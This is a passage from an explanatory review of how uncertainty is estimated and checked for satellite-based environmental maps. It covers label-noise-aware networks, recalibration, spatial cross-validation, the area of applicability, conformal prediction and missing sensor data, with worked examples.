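More elaborate methods did not help much. Ensembles of five networks made better maps than single networks, but their uncertainty estimates were no better at identifying errors, and disagreement between ensemble members was a particularly poor indicator. The best indicator was one minus the highest class probability, which any classifier provides without extra computation. The type of network mattered more, and a transformer clearly outperformed two convolutional networks on the crop maps. Leaving uncertain pixels blank made the rest of the map more precise, but the map then missed more of each crop.

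### Networks that allow for wrong labels

A network can also learn that some labels are less reliable than others. Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation*, tested this on four tasks with different sources of label noise:

- The land-cover labels come from a European database to which countries contributed with different methods.
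- The outlines of landslides in Japan, drawn in the field, do not line up exactly with the radar images.
- In radar measurements of volcanoes, the atmosphere produces patterns that look like moving ground.
- In the Greek wildfire data, a dangerous day counts as safe if nothing happened to ignite.

An ordinary classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities. The noise-aware version predicts a mean score $f_c$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for each class $c$. It then draws $S=1{,}000$ sets of random scores and averages the resulting probabilities:

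$$p_c=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\exp(u_c^s/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(u_k^s/\tau)},\qquad u_c^s=f_c+\sigma_c\,\epsilon_c^s.$$

The $\epsilon_c^s$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and the team tuned the parameter $\tau$ for each task. For an ambiguous image, the network can increase $\sigma_c$ instead of distorting its mean scores to fit a label that may be wrong. The team used the variance of the 1,000 probabilities as the aleatoric uncertainty.

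The table compares ordinary and noise-aware versions. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms at one decision threshold, and the area under the precision-recall curve does so across all thresholds. Higher values are better for both measures.

| Task | Network | F1: ordinary → noise-aware | Precision-recall area: ordinary → noise-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | ResNet-50 | 0.748 → 0.754 | 0.816 → 0.829 |
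| Wildfire danger | LSTM | 0.767 → 0.776 | 0.872 → 0.883 |
| Landslides | U-Net++ | 0.545 → 0.593 | 0.660 → 0.640 |
| Volcanoes | ResNet-18 | 0.402 → 0.387 | 0.357 → 0.304 |
| Volcanoes | ResNet-50 | 0.436 → 0.518 | 0.437 → 0.518 |
| Volcanoes | DenseNet121 | 0.339 → 0.495 | 0.359 → 0.468 |

The largest gains were for volcanoes, where the labels are especially hard to assign, but the smallest network got worse on that task. The gains for land cover and wildfire were about 0.01, and the team gives no range over repeated training runs, so they could be due to chance.

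In the discard test, the loss fell at every step for land cover and wildfire, at 78% of the steps for landslides and at 44% for volcanoes. Kondylatos and colleagues call the uncertainties reliable across all four tasks, but the volcano result is too weak to support that. The wildfire network also has a serious weakness, because its uncertainty was usually low when it missed a real fire. A fire service that reviewed only the uncertain forecasts would therefore overlook many of the worst mistakes. The study tested only how the uncertainties rank the predictions, so it doesn't show whether their size matches the real errors.

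### Recalibration after training

If the order is right and the size is wrong, a correction after training may be enough. For classifiers, the usual method is temperature scaling. It divides all the class scores $u_k$ by one number $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(u_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(u_j/T)}.$$

If a network gives two classes scores of 3 and 0, its confidence in the first is 95%. Dividing both scores by a temperature $T$ of 2 reduces this to 82%. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the best log score on labelled images held out from training.

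For heights or biomass, one can multiply all the predicted standard deviations by a constant. The dropout network in Guaviare would need a factor of about 4.1. Conformal prediction sets the factor from the observed errors without assuming a bell curve. For 90% intervals and 999 reference pixels, one sorts the absolute values of $z$ and takes the 900th smallest. If that value is 2.4, each new interval extends 2.4 predicted standard deviations either side of the estimate, instead of the 1.64 for a bell curve. On average, at least 90% of new values then fall inside their intervals if the new and reference pixels are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mixture of places and conditions.

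Scaling every uncertainty on the map by the same factor leaves the ranking of pixels by uncertainty unchanged, and it can make intervals right on average but still too narrow for tall forest. The reference pixels also have to be independent of the training data. Sialelli, Young and colleagues warn in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (2026) that splitting data by Sentinel-2's tile grid can put the same land in both training and test sets, because the tiles overlap. Errors on land the model was trained on are smaller than its errors elsewhere, so a correction based on them would be too small.

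Recalibration can also fail to help when conditions change afterwards. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature-scaling parameter on 400 clear images per dataset, then added artificial cloud to the test images. At medium severity, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. The calibration error of the networks pretrained on satellite data was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Discarding the least confident tenth of predictions helped less and less as the cloud thickened, because many wrong predictions were confident.

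Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, which predicts a distribution of possible scores, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A mapmaker would have to know how cloudy the images will be to decide whether the replacement is worthwhile.

### Which inputs cause the uncertainty?

Most attribution methods can explain an uncertainty as well as a prediction. If a network outputs a standard deviation, one can hide a band and record how the standard deviation changes, or apply integrated gradients to it. *Uncertainty Exploration* (2023) introduces U-RISE, which hides parts of a radar image to map the reflections that make a Bayesian object detector more or less uncertain.

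Standard attribution methods may need changes to explain uncertainty. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) reports that simple adaptations perform poorly on images. One difficulty is that a network may be very uncertain about a black image used as the baseline. The paper starts from a reference image without predictive uncertainty and uses an image-generating model to keep the steps between it and the actual image realistic.

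Explaining a model's uncertainty may also add little to an explanation of its prediction. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a network that corrects a spacecraft's gyroscopes. The same gyroscope axis most influenced both the correction and its uncertainty.

None of these three studies made an environmental map. The closest environmental example is *Confidence-Filtered Relevance (CFR)* (2025), which assesses the naturalness of landscapes and groups attribution maps by the network's confidence. Those maps explain the prediction, so they do not show what made the network uncertain.

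The simulated trees would allow a test with a known answer. The biomass equation squares the diameter, so with equal percentage noise in both measurements, diameter causes about 80% of the variance in biomass and height about 20%. A forester needs these shares to decide which measurement to improve. Attributing the predicted standard deviation instead explains why one tree's uncertainty is larger than another's, and does not provide the shares. For example, if a tree has twice the diameter and twice the height of the baseline tree, diameter accounts for two thirds of the increase in the logarithm of the standard deviation.

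## What happens in places that the training data do not cover?

Every check on a map's errors needs reference data, and most of it comes from places that are well funded and easy to reach. Forest inventory crews, for example, work near roads and in managed forests. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) uses more than 190,000 inventory plots from five central African countries, with 11.8 million measured trees. Even these plots form dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them. *Predicting into unknown space* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) cites a global map of soil worms that covers central Africa and north-eastern Asia without any training data from either.

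Unsampled places often differ from sampled ones. For example, loggers are more likely to have cut the forest near a road, so a model trained on data from there has few very large trees to learn from.

### Why random splits flatter a model

Researchers often test a model on a random tenth of their reference data. If the data are clustered, nearly every test pixel has training pixels close by. Nearby places tend to resemble each other (spatial autocorrelation), so a model can score well by reproducing the values of nearby training pixels.

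Ploton and colleagues combined their plots into about 60,000 pixels, each 1 km wide, and trained a random forest to predict biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain. Biomass was correlated between places up to about 120 km apart. When they tested the model on randomly chosen pixels, its R² was 0.53 and its root-mean-square error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When they held out whole clusters of pixels instead, the R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the average biomass everywhere would have given an error of 82 tonnes per hectare.

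They also tested one pixel at a time after removing all training pixels within a chosen radius. The R² was 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 km and close to zero beyond 100 km. A model given only coordinates did about as well at every radius. They could also predict a pixel's coordinates from its satellite and environmental inputs, with an error of about 25 km. The biomass model had therefore probably learned to identify a pixel's location and return the biomass typical of that area, much as a probe can predict climate from an embedding that reveals location.

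### Spatial block cross-validation

Spatial block cross-validation separates test data from training data in space. The researcher divides the study area into blocks and assigns each block to one of, for example, ten groups, called folds. A model trained on nine folds predicts the tenth, and this repeats until each fold has been tested once. The errors from all ten rounds are combined to estimate the model's error.

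The blocks need to be much larger than the distance over which the model's errors are correlated. Otherwise, a test pixel near the edge of one block still has informative neighbours in the next. Sialelli and colleagues explain that when the study area is too small for large blocks, researchers can solve this problem by removing the training data from a strip along the edges, called a buffer.

Major mapping projects do not always separate their data this way. According to Sialelli and colleagues, WorldCereal, a global system for mapping cropland and crop types, splits its data at random, although it also checks its cropland map against a separate sample. The global canopy height project by Pauls and colleagues holds out a square 960 m wide in each Sentinel-2 tile and keeps training patches at least 360 m away from test patches. Its test errors therefore measure accuracy close to training data,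 which is appropriate for most of the tropics, where GEDI has measured heights nearly everywhere, but not for the forests north of GEDI's range.

Spatial cross-validation can also be too pessimistic. Imagine a biomass map with these average errors:

| Distance to the nearest training plot | Share of the map | Average error per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 km | 70% | 20 tonnes |
| 10 to 100 km | 20% | 40 tonnes |
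| Over 100 km | 10% | 60 tonnes |

The average error of the whole map is 0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 28 tonnes. A random split of the clustered plots would give an estimate of about 20 tonnes, because nearly all test plots have close neighbours. Very large blocks would give about 60 tonnes, because every plot is tested as if it were in an unsampled region. The 60-tonne estimate is reasonable for the remote tenth of the map, but it is more than twice the map's average error.

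Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue that spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy. The alternative is a probability sample, in which researchers choose test sites at random from the whole map and then measure them. This gives an unbiased estimate of the average error without any assumption about autocorrelation. But it is expensive, and the random sites include the remote places that crews originally avoided. Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report that researchers agree such a sample is ideal, but not on what to do in the common case where none exists.

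One compromise is to choose the folds so that the distances between test and training plots match the distances between the map's pixels and the plots. In the example, about 70% of the test plots would then have a training plot within 10 km. This works only if some plots are isolated enough to represent the remote areas.

### When all the models are wrong together

A single average error, however well estimated, does not show which pixels are unreliable. The spread of an ensemble's predictions is used to identify them, but it can stay small far from the training data. Suppose five networks trained on European forests estimate the height of a mangrove at 21 to 23 m, but the trees are 12 m tall. The spread suggests an uncertainty of about 1 m, while the error is about 10 m.

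Such agreement is likely because networks with the same training data tend to learn the same regional biases, as Sialelli and colleagues warn. In a random forest, each tree predicts the average of a group of training examples. If the warmest training site has a mean temperature of 25 °C, a tree puts a site at 30 °C in the same group as one at 26 °C. The trees' predictions, and the spread between them, therefore stay the same however far above 25 °C the new site is.

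Ensembles do not always fail in this way. The global canopy height map, for example, had higher uncertainties in Alaska. But an uncertainty that rises from 4 to 6 m is still misleading if the typical error there is 12 m.

### Measuring the distance to the training data

Meyer and Pebesma suggest comparing a new pixel's inputs directly with those of the training data. The result, which they call the dissimilarity index, measures distance between input values rather than distance on the ground, so a pixel 1,000 km away can be similar to the training data and a nearby mountain top can be very different.

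The method first standardises each input $j$, using the average and standard deviation of the training data. It then multiplies the input by $w_j$, its importance in the trained model, so that inputs the model hardly uses have little effect. The distance between two places $a$ and $b$ with standardised inputs $x$ is

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_{a,j}-x_{b,j})^2},$$

and the dissimilarity index of a new pixel $k$ is its distance to the nearest training point, divided by the average distance $\bar d$ between all pairs of training points:

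$$\mathrm{DI}_k=\frac{\min_i d(k,i)}{\bar d}.$$

Suppose a model uses near-infrared reflectance, with an importance of 3, and elevation, with an importance of 1. The nearest training point differs from the new pixel by 0.5 standard deviations in near-infrared and by 2 in elevation. Multiplying each difference by its importance gives a distance of $\sqrt{1.5^2+2^2}=2.5$. If training points are 5 apart on average, the index is $2.5/5=0.5$. An index of 0 means a training point has the same inputs as the new pixel, and an index above 1 means the nearest training point is further away than the average distance between training points.

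A threshold on the index defines the area of applicability, the part of the map where the model's cross-validation error should hold on average. To set it, Meyer and Pebesma also calculate the index for each training point, using the distance to the nearest training point in a different fold. This reproduces how unfamiliar the test points were during cross-validation. They set the threshold so that 95% of the training points fall below it. The version published in 2021 uses a different rule, which *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models, gives as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

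Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95% threshold by simulation. They created 81 artificial variables across Europe from real climate data, so they knew the true value everywhere. For each variable, they drew random samples of 25 to 100 places and trained a random forest, for a total of 972 cases. With the 95% threshold, the error inside the area of applicability was, on average, almost equal to the cross-validation error.

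In one case with 50 training places and values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it, where the predictions were nearly unrelated to the true values. The Alps and the west coast of Norway stood out as unlike the training data. The index of dissimilarity to the training data had a correlation of 0.71 with the true error, while the spread between the trees' predictions had a very different pattern from the errors.

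In a second example, which bears on the dispute over cross-validation, Meyer and Pebesma placed ten training points around each of the 50 places. Random cross-validation then gave an error of 0.021, and holding out whole clusters gave 0.039. Each estimate was about right within its own area of applicability, where the true errors were 0.024 for the random version and 0.043 for the cluster version. The area for the random version was much smaller because it included only pixels very similar to a training point, so the lower error applied to only a small part of the map.

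These simulations favoured the method because the artificial variables depended entirely on the climate inputs, which made unfamiliar inputs the main cause of error. For tree height or biomass, much of the error comes from noise and saturation, and Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship between the index and the error. They also note that a high index means the error is unknown, not necessarily large.

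Some of the choices in the formula are arbitrary. Taking the logarithm of an input leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can greatly change the area of applicability. A single isolated training point can also make an unusual pixel look familiar. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for the method, adds a measure of how many training points are near a pixel, which helps with this problem. The index also depends only on the inputs, so if two forests look the same in the satellite data but differ in height because of their species, the index is low for both.

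### Fifty plant datasets

Meyer and Pebesma designed their index for models with a modest number of inputs. *Uncertainty Assessment in Deep Learning-based Plant Trait Retrievals from Hyperspectral data* (Cherif, Kattenborn and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to a deep network with 1,522 spectral bands as inputs. The network estimates six plant traits, including leaf mass per area, nitrogen, chlorophyll and leaf area index (the leaf area above each square metre of ground).

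The team had 50 datasets from forests, grasslands, shrublands and farmland. To measure the network's errors on vegetation from sources it was not trained on, they trained it 50 times, each time leaving out a different dataset and testing it on that one.

For each left-out sample, they measured how different its spectrum $x$ was from each training spectrum $z$, using the cosine distance:

$$d(x,z)=1-\frac{x\cdot z}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}.$$

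This distance compares the shapes of the spectra and ignores overall brightness, so a shaded leaf and a sunlit leaf with the same spectral shape have a distance of zero. The team took the median distance to the 50 nearest training samples, so that a single odd neighbour has little effect, and divided it by the average for the training set. They calculated a second index in the same way from the network's embeddings.

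They then used quantile regression to predict, from the two indices, the value that 95% of the absolute errors stay below:

$$\hat q_{0.95}=a+b_1\,\mathrm{DI}_{\text{spectrum}}+b_2\,\mathrm{DI}_{\text{embedding}}.$$

Cherif and colleagues fitted $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ separately for each trait, after transforming the indices to make them less skewed. This gives an upper bound for the error in the trait's own units, which a plain dissimilarity index cannot do. About 95% of the errors fell below the bound. The spectral index had more influence than the embedding index for every trait. They suggest that the embedding leaves out spectral details that are irrelevant to the traits but would reveal an unfamiliar surface.

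The team next applied the method to a satellite image of the Leipzig area with 30 m pixels and an aerial image from the United States with 1 m pixels. Both contain water, shadow and other surfaces absent from the training data, and the uncertainty should be higher for these surfaces than for vegetation. The team measured the separation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of uncertainty for vegetation and for the other surfaces. If the gap is largest at a value that 80% of vegetation pixels and 15% of the others fall below, the distance is 0.65. The table gives averages over the six traits.

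| Method | Satellite image, 30 m | Aerial image, 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to training data | 0.648 | 0.795 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks that also predict a variance | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| Ensemble of 50 ordinary networks | 0.337 | 0.465 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.212 | 0.328 |

The distance-based method was also 2.6 to 7.7 times faster when making a map, because the network runs only once per pixel. Training took about as long as for an ensemble, since the method needed the 50 networks to obtain its errors. Using fewer, larger folds would shorten training.

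The vegetation comparison is harder to interpret because Cherif and colleagues used a calibration measure that is zero when the estimated uncertainty equals the root-mean-square error, but all the methods produced 95% bounds. For bell-shaped errors, a correct 95% bound should be about twice the root-mean-square error and would score about 0.49. The distance-based method came close to this, scoring 0.44 to 0.53. The ensemble of ordinary networks scored between 0.12 and 0.65, depending on the trait. Its lowest scores probably mean that its 95% bounds were only about as large as a typical error. Dropout scored 13 to 21, so its bounds were far too small.

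The method fails for leaf area index because the signal saturates. The network's estimates level off at about 4 to 5, while the measured values reach about 6. Dense canopies look alike, so they are close to the training data despite their large errors. Sparse canopies, whose errors are small, are farther away because visible soil and litter make them look different from one another. The regression therefore associated greater distance with smaller errors, and it gave water, cloud and shadow in the satellite image a lower uncertainty than dense vegetation.

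The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance ignores direction, so the average of 0.648 includes this reversed result as good separation. The two images had no measured traits, so they cannot show whether the method's bounds are right in an unfamiliar kind of forest. They do show that it can flag pixels without vegetation, which a land-cover map could partly do as well. Tree height and biomass saturate similarly, so a distance-based uncertainty for those maps would need to be checked in tall forest first.

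### Conformal prediction with 19 trees

Conformal prediction can rescale a model's uncertainty estimates, but its coverage guarantee also holds for a model that gives only a single estimate. In the split version, the researcher trains the model on one part of the reference data, uses its errors on a second part, the calibration set, to set the width of the intervals, and checks on a third part, the test set, whether the intervals contain the reference values as often as intended.

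Suppose a forester has 19 calibration trees and sorts the absolute errors of the predicted heights, in metres:

0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3, 3.8, 4.4, 5.1, 6.0, 9.5

For $n$ calibration errors and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the half-width of the interval is the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% intervals, $k=\lceil 20\times0.9\rceil=18$. The 18th smallest error is 6.0 m, so a predicted height of 24 m gets an interval from 18 to 30 m.

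Including the unknown error of a new tree, there are 20 errors, of which 19 are known. If the new tree is no different from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval contains the true height if the rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its larger errors make the intervals wider. The number of trees limits how high the guaranteed coverage can be. Guaranteeing 99% coverage would require $k = 20$, but only 19 errors are known, so no finite interval can do so.

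Exchangeability is the condition that the new tree is no different from the others. Formally, the joint distribution of the 20 errors must stay the same when they are reordered. This holds if all 20 trees are a random sample from the same forest. It generally fails if the other 19 are in Bavaria and the new one is in the Congo.

All the intervals in this simple version have the same width. A common refinement starts with the intervals from a quantile regression and widens or narrows them by an amount found in the same way, so pixels that are harder to predict keep wider intervals.

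### Three maps with conformal intervals

Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction*, reviewed 89 machine-learning datasets in the catalogues of Google Earth Engine, a platform for satellite data, and found that only 20 cited a study that quantified uncertainty. They then added conformal prediction to three maps. For land cover and tree species, the method gives each pixel a set of possible classes instead of an interval.

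| Map | Target coverage | Measured coverage | Average size of set or interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global land cover | 90% | 89% | 2.5 of 9 classes |
| Canopy height in Africa | 95% | 95.15% | 9.28 m |
| Invasive trees in South Africa | 90% | 92% | 1.53 classes |

The hardest test was of the African height map, for which Singh and colleagues randomly assigned whole countries to training, calibration or testing. The test heights therefore came from countries absent from the training and calibration data. The intervals still covered 95.15% of these heights, almost exactly the intended share. However, this figure is an average over more than 31 million heights from a limited number of countries, and it does not show whether the intervals work in each country or in tall rainforest.

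The other two maps were tested on random splits of the data, which give weaker evidence of how the maps perform in new regions. The reference data for invasive trees also came only from natural land, so the measured 92% does not apply to the farms and towns on the same map, where the team found high uncertainty.

### How geography breaks the guarantee

The guarantee concerns average coverage. If 80% of a map is lowland forest with 95% coverage and the rest is mountain forest with 70% coverage, the average is 90% and the guarantee is met, but the intervals miss 30% of the true heights in the mountains. A 70% label would be more accurate for a user who works only there.

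Calibrating each group separately can help if the groups are known in advance. For example, an analyst could calculate one half-width for the lowlands and another for the mountains. Each group needs at least nine calibration errors for a 90% interval, and in practice many more for a stable one, so the approach does not help in a region without reference data.

The average guarantee can also fail because of geography, most obviously when the calibration region differs from the mapped region. *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (2026) tested this using a known mean and covariance. Ordinary conformal prediction and a spatial version both came close to the intended coverage when at least some of the calibration data were in the same cluster of places as the target, but both fell short when all of the calibration data were in another cluster.

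Clustering within the calibration data causes a subtler problem. If all 19 trees are in one valley, their errors probably resemble each other, and the 18th smallest error is a poor guide to errors in the next valley. Sialelli and colleagues describe this as a smaller effective sample size. Measurements taken close together in time can cause the same problem. *Gaussian Process Decorrelation for Spatiotemporal Deep Learning-Based Snow Water Equivalent Prediction* (2026) applies conformal prediction to estimates of the water stored in snow, and acknowledges that the guarantee may hold only approximately because stations, years and successive days are related.

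### Weighted and local versions

Newer versions give more weight to calibration errors from places that resemble the new one. Let $w_i$ be the weight of calibration error $i$ and $w_{\text{new}}$ the weight of the new pixel. Each calibration error then counts for a share

$$p_i=\frac{w_i}{w_{\text{new}}+\sum_j w_j},$$

and the half-width is the smallest error at which the shares, added up from the smallest error, reach 90%. With 19 equal weights, each share is 1/20 and the answer is again the 18th error.

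Now suppose that only four of the 19 trees grow in forest like the new pixel's, and the others get a weight of zero. Each of the four has a share of 1/5, for a total of only 80%, so the method cannot give a finite 90% interval. This is correct, because four trees are too few to support one. Less strict weights would give a finite interval by using errors from less similar forests, but its coverage might be wrong.

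Such weights can correct for a different mix of familiar conditions, such as more mountains in the new region than in the calibration data. If the relationship between image and height changes, the weights cannot correct for it, because errors in the calibration data no longer represent errors in the new region.

*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tests a local version on satellite images with 62 types of land use from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. Coverage averaged 88.59% over 50 repetitions, against a target of 90%, and the median prediction set contained about seven labels. Coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania but lower in Asia and Europe, even though the sets were larger there. All five regions supplied labelled data, so the result does not show how the method would perform on a continent without labelled data.

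Singh and colleagues criticise the area of applicability for how much computation it needs and for its lack of a coverage guarantee. The criticism is fair, but the guarantee of their own method, conformal prediction, depends on exchangeability, which is least plausible in the places the area of applicability excludes. A mapmaker could therefore use both, giving conformal intervals inside the area of applicability and marking the rest of the map as untested.

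### Mapping where the uncertainty has been tested

Sialelli and colleagues propose publishing a map of this kind with three categories. The first includes places where reference data are dense enough to check coverage directly, ideally for each biome. The second includes places that have no reference data, but for which the mapmaker has held out an entire comparable region from training and checked that the uncertainty rises there and matches the errors. Ordinary block cross-validation is not enough for this category because it mostly tests gaps between sampled areas. The third includes places where neither check is possible, and the documentation should state that the uncertainty there is unverified.

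For a European height map trained on GEDI, France would belong in the first category. Northern Finland could too, if the mapmaker checked the map against Finnish airborne lidar. Without that check, it could at best be in the second category, after a test on a held-out region with similar boreal forest. Sialelli and colleagues recommend doing these checks before producing the full map, because running a model over the whole world usually takes more computing than retraining it. The dissimilarity index needs only the satellite inputs, so mapmakers can use it in advance to choose which regions to hold out and to find where new field plots would add the most.

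## What happens when clouds, sensors or dates are missing?

A forest height map of France can agree well with airborne lidar overall and still be unreliable for a hillside that was under cloud all July. The network was trained on similar forest, but part of its input for that hillside is missing. Instruments can also fail. The radar satellite Sentinel-1B stopped operating at the end of 2021, and a fault has left gaps in Landsat 7 images since 2003.

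Most networks require a fixed set of input values, so the mapmaker has to fill in missing values or use a network that can work without them. This choice affects the prediction, its uncertainty and its explanation.

### Ways to cope with a gap

The simplest way to handle missing data is to fill the gap with a fixed number, such as zero or the average of the training data. *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation* (Mena, Arenas and Dengel, 2024) describes three alternatives. The first is to copy the missing values from a similar training example, such as a pixel with nearly the same radar signal and a clear July image. The second is to train another model to reconstruct the missing data, for example by translating radar into an optical image. The third is to design the network to leave out the missing sensor, usually by averaging over the sensors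 that remain.

Training can also prepare a network for missing data. Sensor dropout hides all the data from randomly chosen sensors at each training step, so the network learns to predict without them. Mena, Arenas and Dengel (2025), in *Missing Data as Augmentation in the Earth Observation Domain*, instead train on every possible combination of data sources. With $m$ sources there are $2^m-1$ combinations, or 63 for six sources. The added computation is limited because each source passes through its own part of the network only once, and only the merging and prediction steps repeat.

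An ensemble of single-sensor models can also handle a missing sensor. Each model makes a complete prediction from its own source, and the final estimate is the average of the predictions available. If the radar is missing, the optical model works as before.

Foundation models increasingly allow for missing data too. *FLORO* (2026) explicitly records which optical, radar and elevation data are available. But *Foundation Models Meet Agriculture* (2026) reports that pretrained models could not compensate for missing inputs that were critical to the task and that the baseline model received.

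### Estimating plant moisture from six sources

Mena and colleagues tested their methods on several datasets, and the clearest failure was on the one for live fuel moisture, which is the water in living plants as a percentage of their dry weight. This dataset has 2,578 samples from the western United States. The inputs are four months of Landsat 8 images and Sentinel-1 radar, plus topography, soil, canopy height and land cover.

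The table compares three methods with all six sources and with only the optical images. The relative error is the average error as a share of the true value, so 0.17 means 17%.

| Method | Relative error, all six sources | Relative error, optical only | R², all six sources | R², optical only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion by averaging features | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.63 | −9.63 |
| Fusion with learned weights | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
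| Ensemble of single-source models | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The averaging network failed badly with optical data alone, even though its training had included that case, possibly because the team decided when to stop training using only predictions made with all six sources. The network with learned weights was at least as good as the ensemble in both situations, so the failure is not typical of fusion.

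The ensemble's error hardly changed when inputs were missing, but the ensemble was much less accurate than the fusion networks when all inputs were available. Its average includes weak predictors, such as the models trained on soil, topography, canopy height or land cover alone, which all had a negative R².

Which method is better depends on how often data are missing. If a share $p$ of the pixels has only optical data and the rest have everything, the averaging network has an expected relative error of $0.173(1-p)+0.907p$, and the ensemble has $0.254(1-p)+0.252p$. The averaging network is better when $p$ is below about 11%. Here the learned weights make the choice unnecessary, but the methods ranked differently on other tasks.

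*On What Depends the Robustness of Multi-source Models to Missing Data* (Mena, Arenas and colleagues, 2025) compares up to six networks on crop maps and on tree species in Germany. The tree data combine Sentinel-2 time series, Sentinel-1 time series and aerial photographs with 20 cm pixels. The most accurate network with all three sources had an F1 score of 68.0, which fell to 27.1 without the photographs and to 5.5 with Sentinel-2 alone. Another network scored 65.6 with all three sources and 55.5 with Sentinel-2 alone.

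A model trained only on Sentinel-2 scored 65.8, so Mena and colleagues recommend a specialised model when only one source is likely to be available. They also found that removing a source sometimes helped. On a global dataset of crop types, an ensemble's score rose from 71.2 to 73.1 without the weather data. Weather may show whether crops can grow somewhere, but it is a poor guide to which crop is growing, so the weather model's predictions probably made the ensemble's average less accurate.

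### Robust because the sensor is ignored

In the 2024 study, Mena and colleagues measured robustness by comparing a model's root-mean-square error with and without the missing data:

$$\mathrm{PRS}=\min\!\left(1,\ \exp\!\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{missing}}}{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{full}}}\right)\right).$$

The robustness score is 1 if the error does not rise when data are missing, and 0.61 if it rises from 10 to 15. A model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the average therefore gets a perfect score. In the fuel moisture test with optical data alone, the ensemble scored 0.91 and the network with learned weights scored 0.61, although their relative errors were the same. The ensemble scored higher only because it was less accurate when it had all the data.

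In the same study, the more robust approach was less accurate when no data were missing. For fuel moisture, an ordinary network that receives all the inputs together had an R² of 0.71, and an ensemble of single-sensor models had 0.31. For fine-particle pollution in five Chinese cities, the figures were 0.92 and 0.31. The difference was much smaller for crop types, with F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.61.

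A model can also be robust to the loss of one sensor because it never used that sensor. In the 2025 tests on the pollution data, Mena and colleagues trained a sensor-dropout network on three groups of measurements: temperature and humidity, pressure and wind, and rainfall. Without temperature and humidity, the network's R² was 0.319, and removing rainfall as well left it at 0.318. Without pressure and wind, the R² was 0.083 with or without rainfall. The network evidently made almost no use of rainfall in these cases, so a broken rain gauge would barely affect it. That may be sensible, because predicting pollution from rainfall alone was less accurate than always predicting the average.

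If accuracy stays stable when a sensor is missing, the network may be ignoring that sensor, or another sensor may carry the same information. One way to distinguish the two cases is to keep all the sensors but replace that sensor's values with values from another place. If the predictions do not change, the network is ignoring the sensor. If they do change, the network uses the sensor when it is present, and the other sensors make up for its absence.

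### How a filled-in value hides uncertainty

Suppose a network predicts tree height $y$ from observed inputs $x_{\text{obs}}$ and a missing input $x_{\text{mis}}$, such as July's near-infrared reflectance. The law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x_{\text{obs}})=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x_{\text{obs}},x_{\text{mis}})\mid x_{\text{obs}}\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_{\text{obs}},x_{\text{mis}}]\mid x_{\text{obs}}\big).$$

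The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if nothing were missing. The second is how much the predicted height varies across the plausible values of the missing input. Filling in a single value treats that value as known, which removes the second term.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 3 m with complete inputs. Each increase of 0.01 in July reflectance raises the expected height by 1 m, and the other months leave July's reflectance uncertain by 0.04. The missing image then contributes 4 m, and the total standard deviation is

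$$\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5\text{ m}.$$

If errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval based on a standard deviation of 3 m extends 4.9 m either side of the estimate. If the real standard deviation is 5 m, that interval contains the true height only about 68% of the time. A correct interval would extend 8.2 m either side.

The loss is smaller when other inputs nearly determine the missing one. If clear images from June and August leave July's reflectance uncertain by only 0.01, the missing image contributes 1 m of uncertainty to the height estimate. The total uncertainty is then 3.2 m, and the narrow interval still contains about 88% of the heights.

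One remedy is multiple imputation, which draws many plausible July values, runs the network on each and includes the spread of the results in the uncertainty estimate. Another is to train on incomplete data and give the network a list of the missing inputs. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, recommend such a list because it lets a network that predicts quantiles widen its intervals when an important input is missing.

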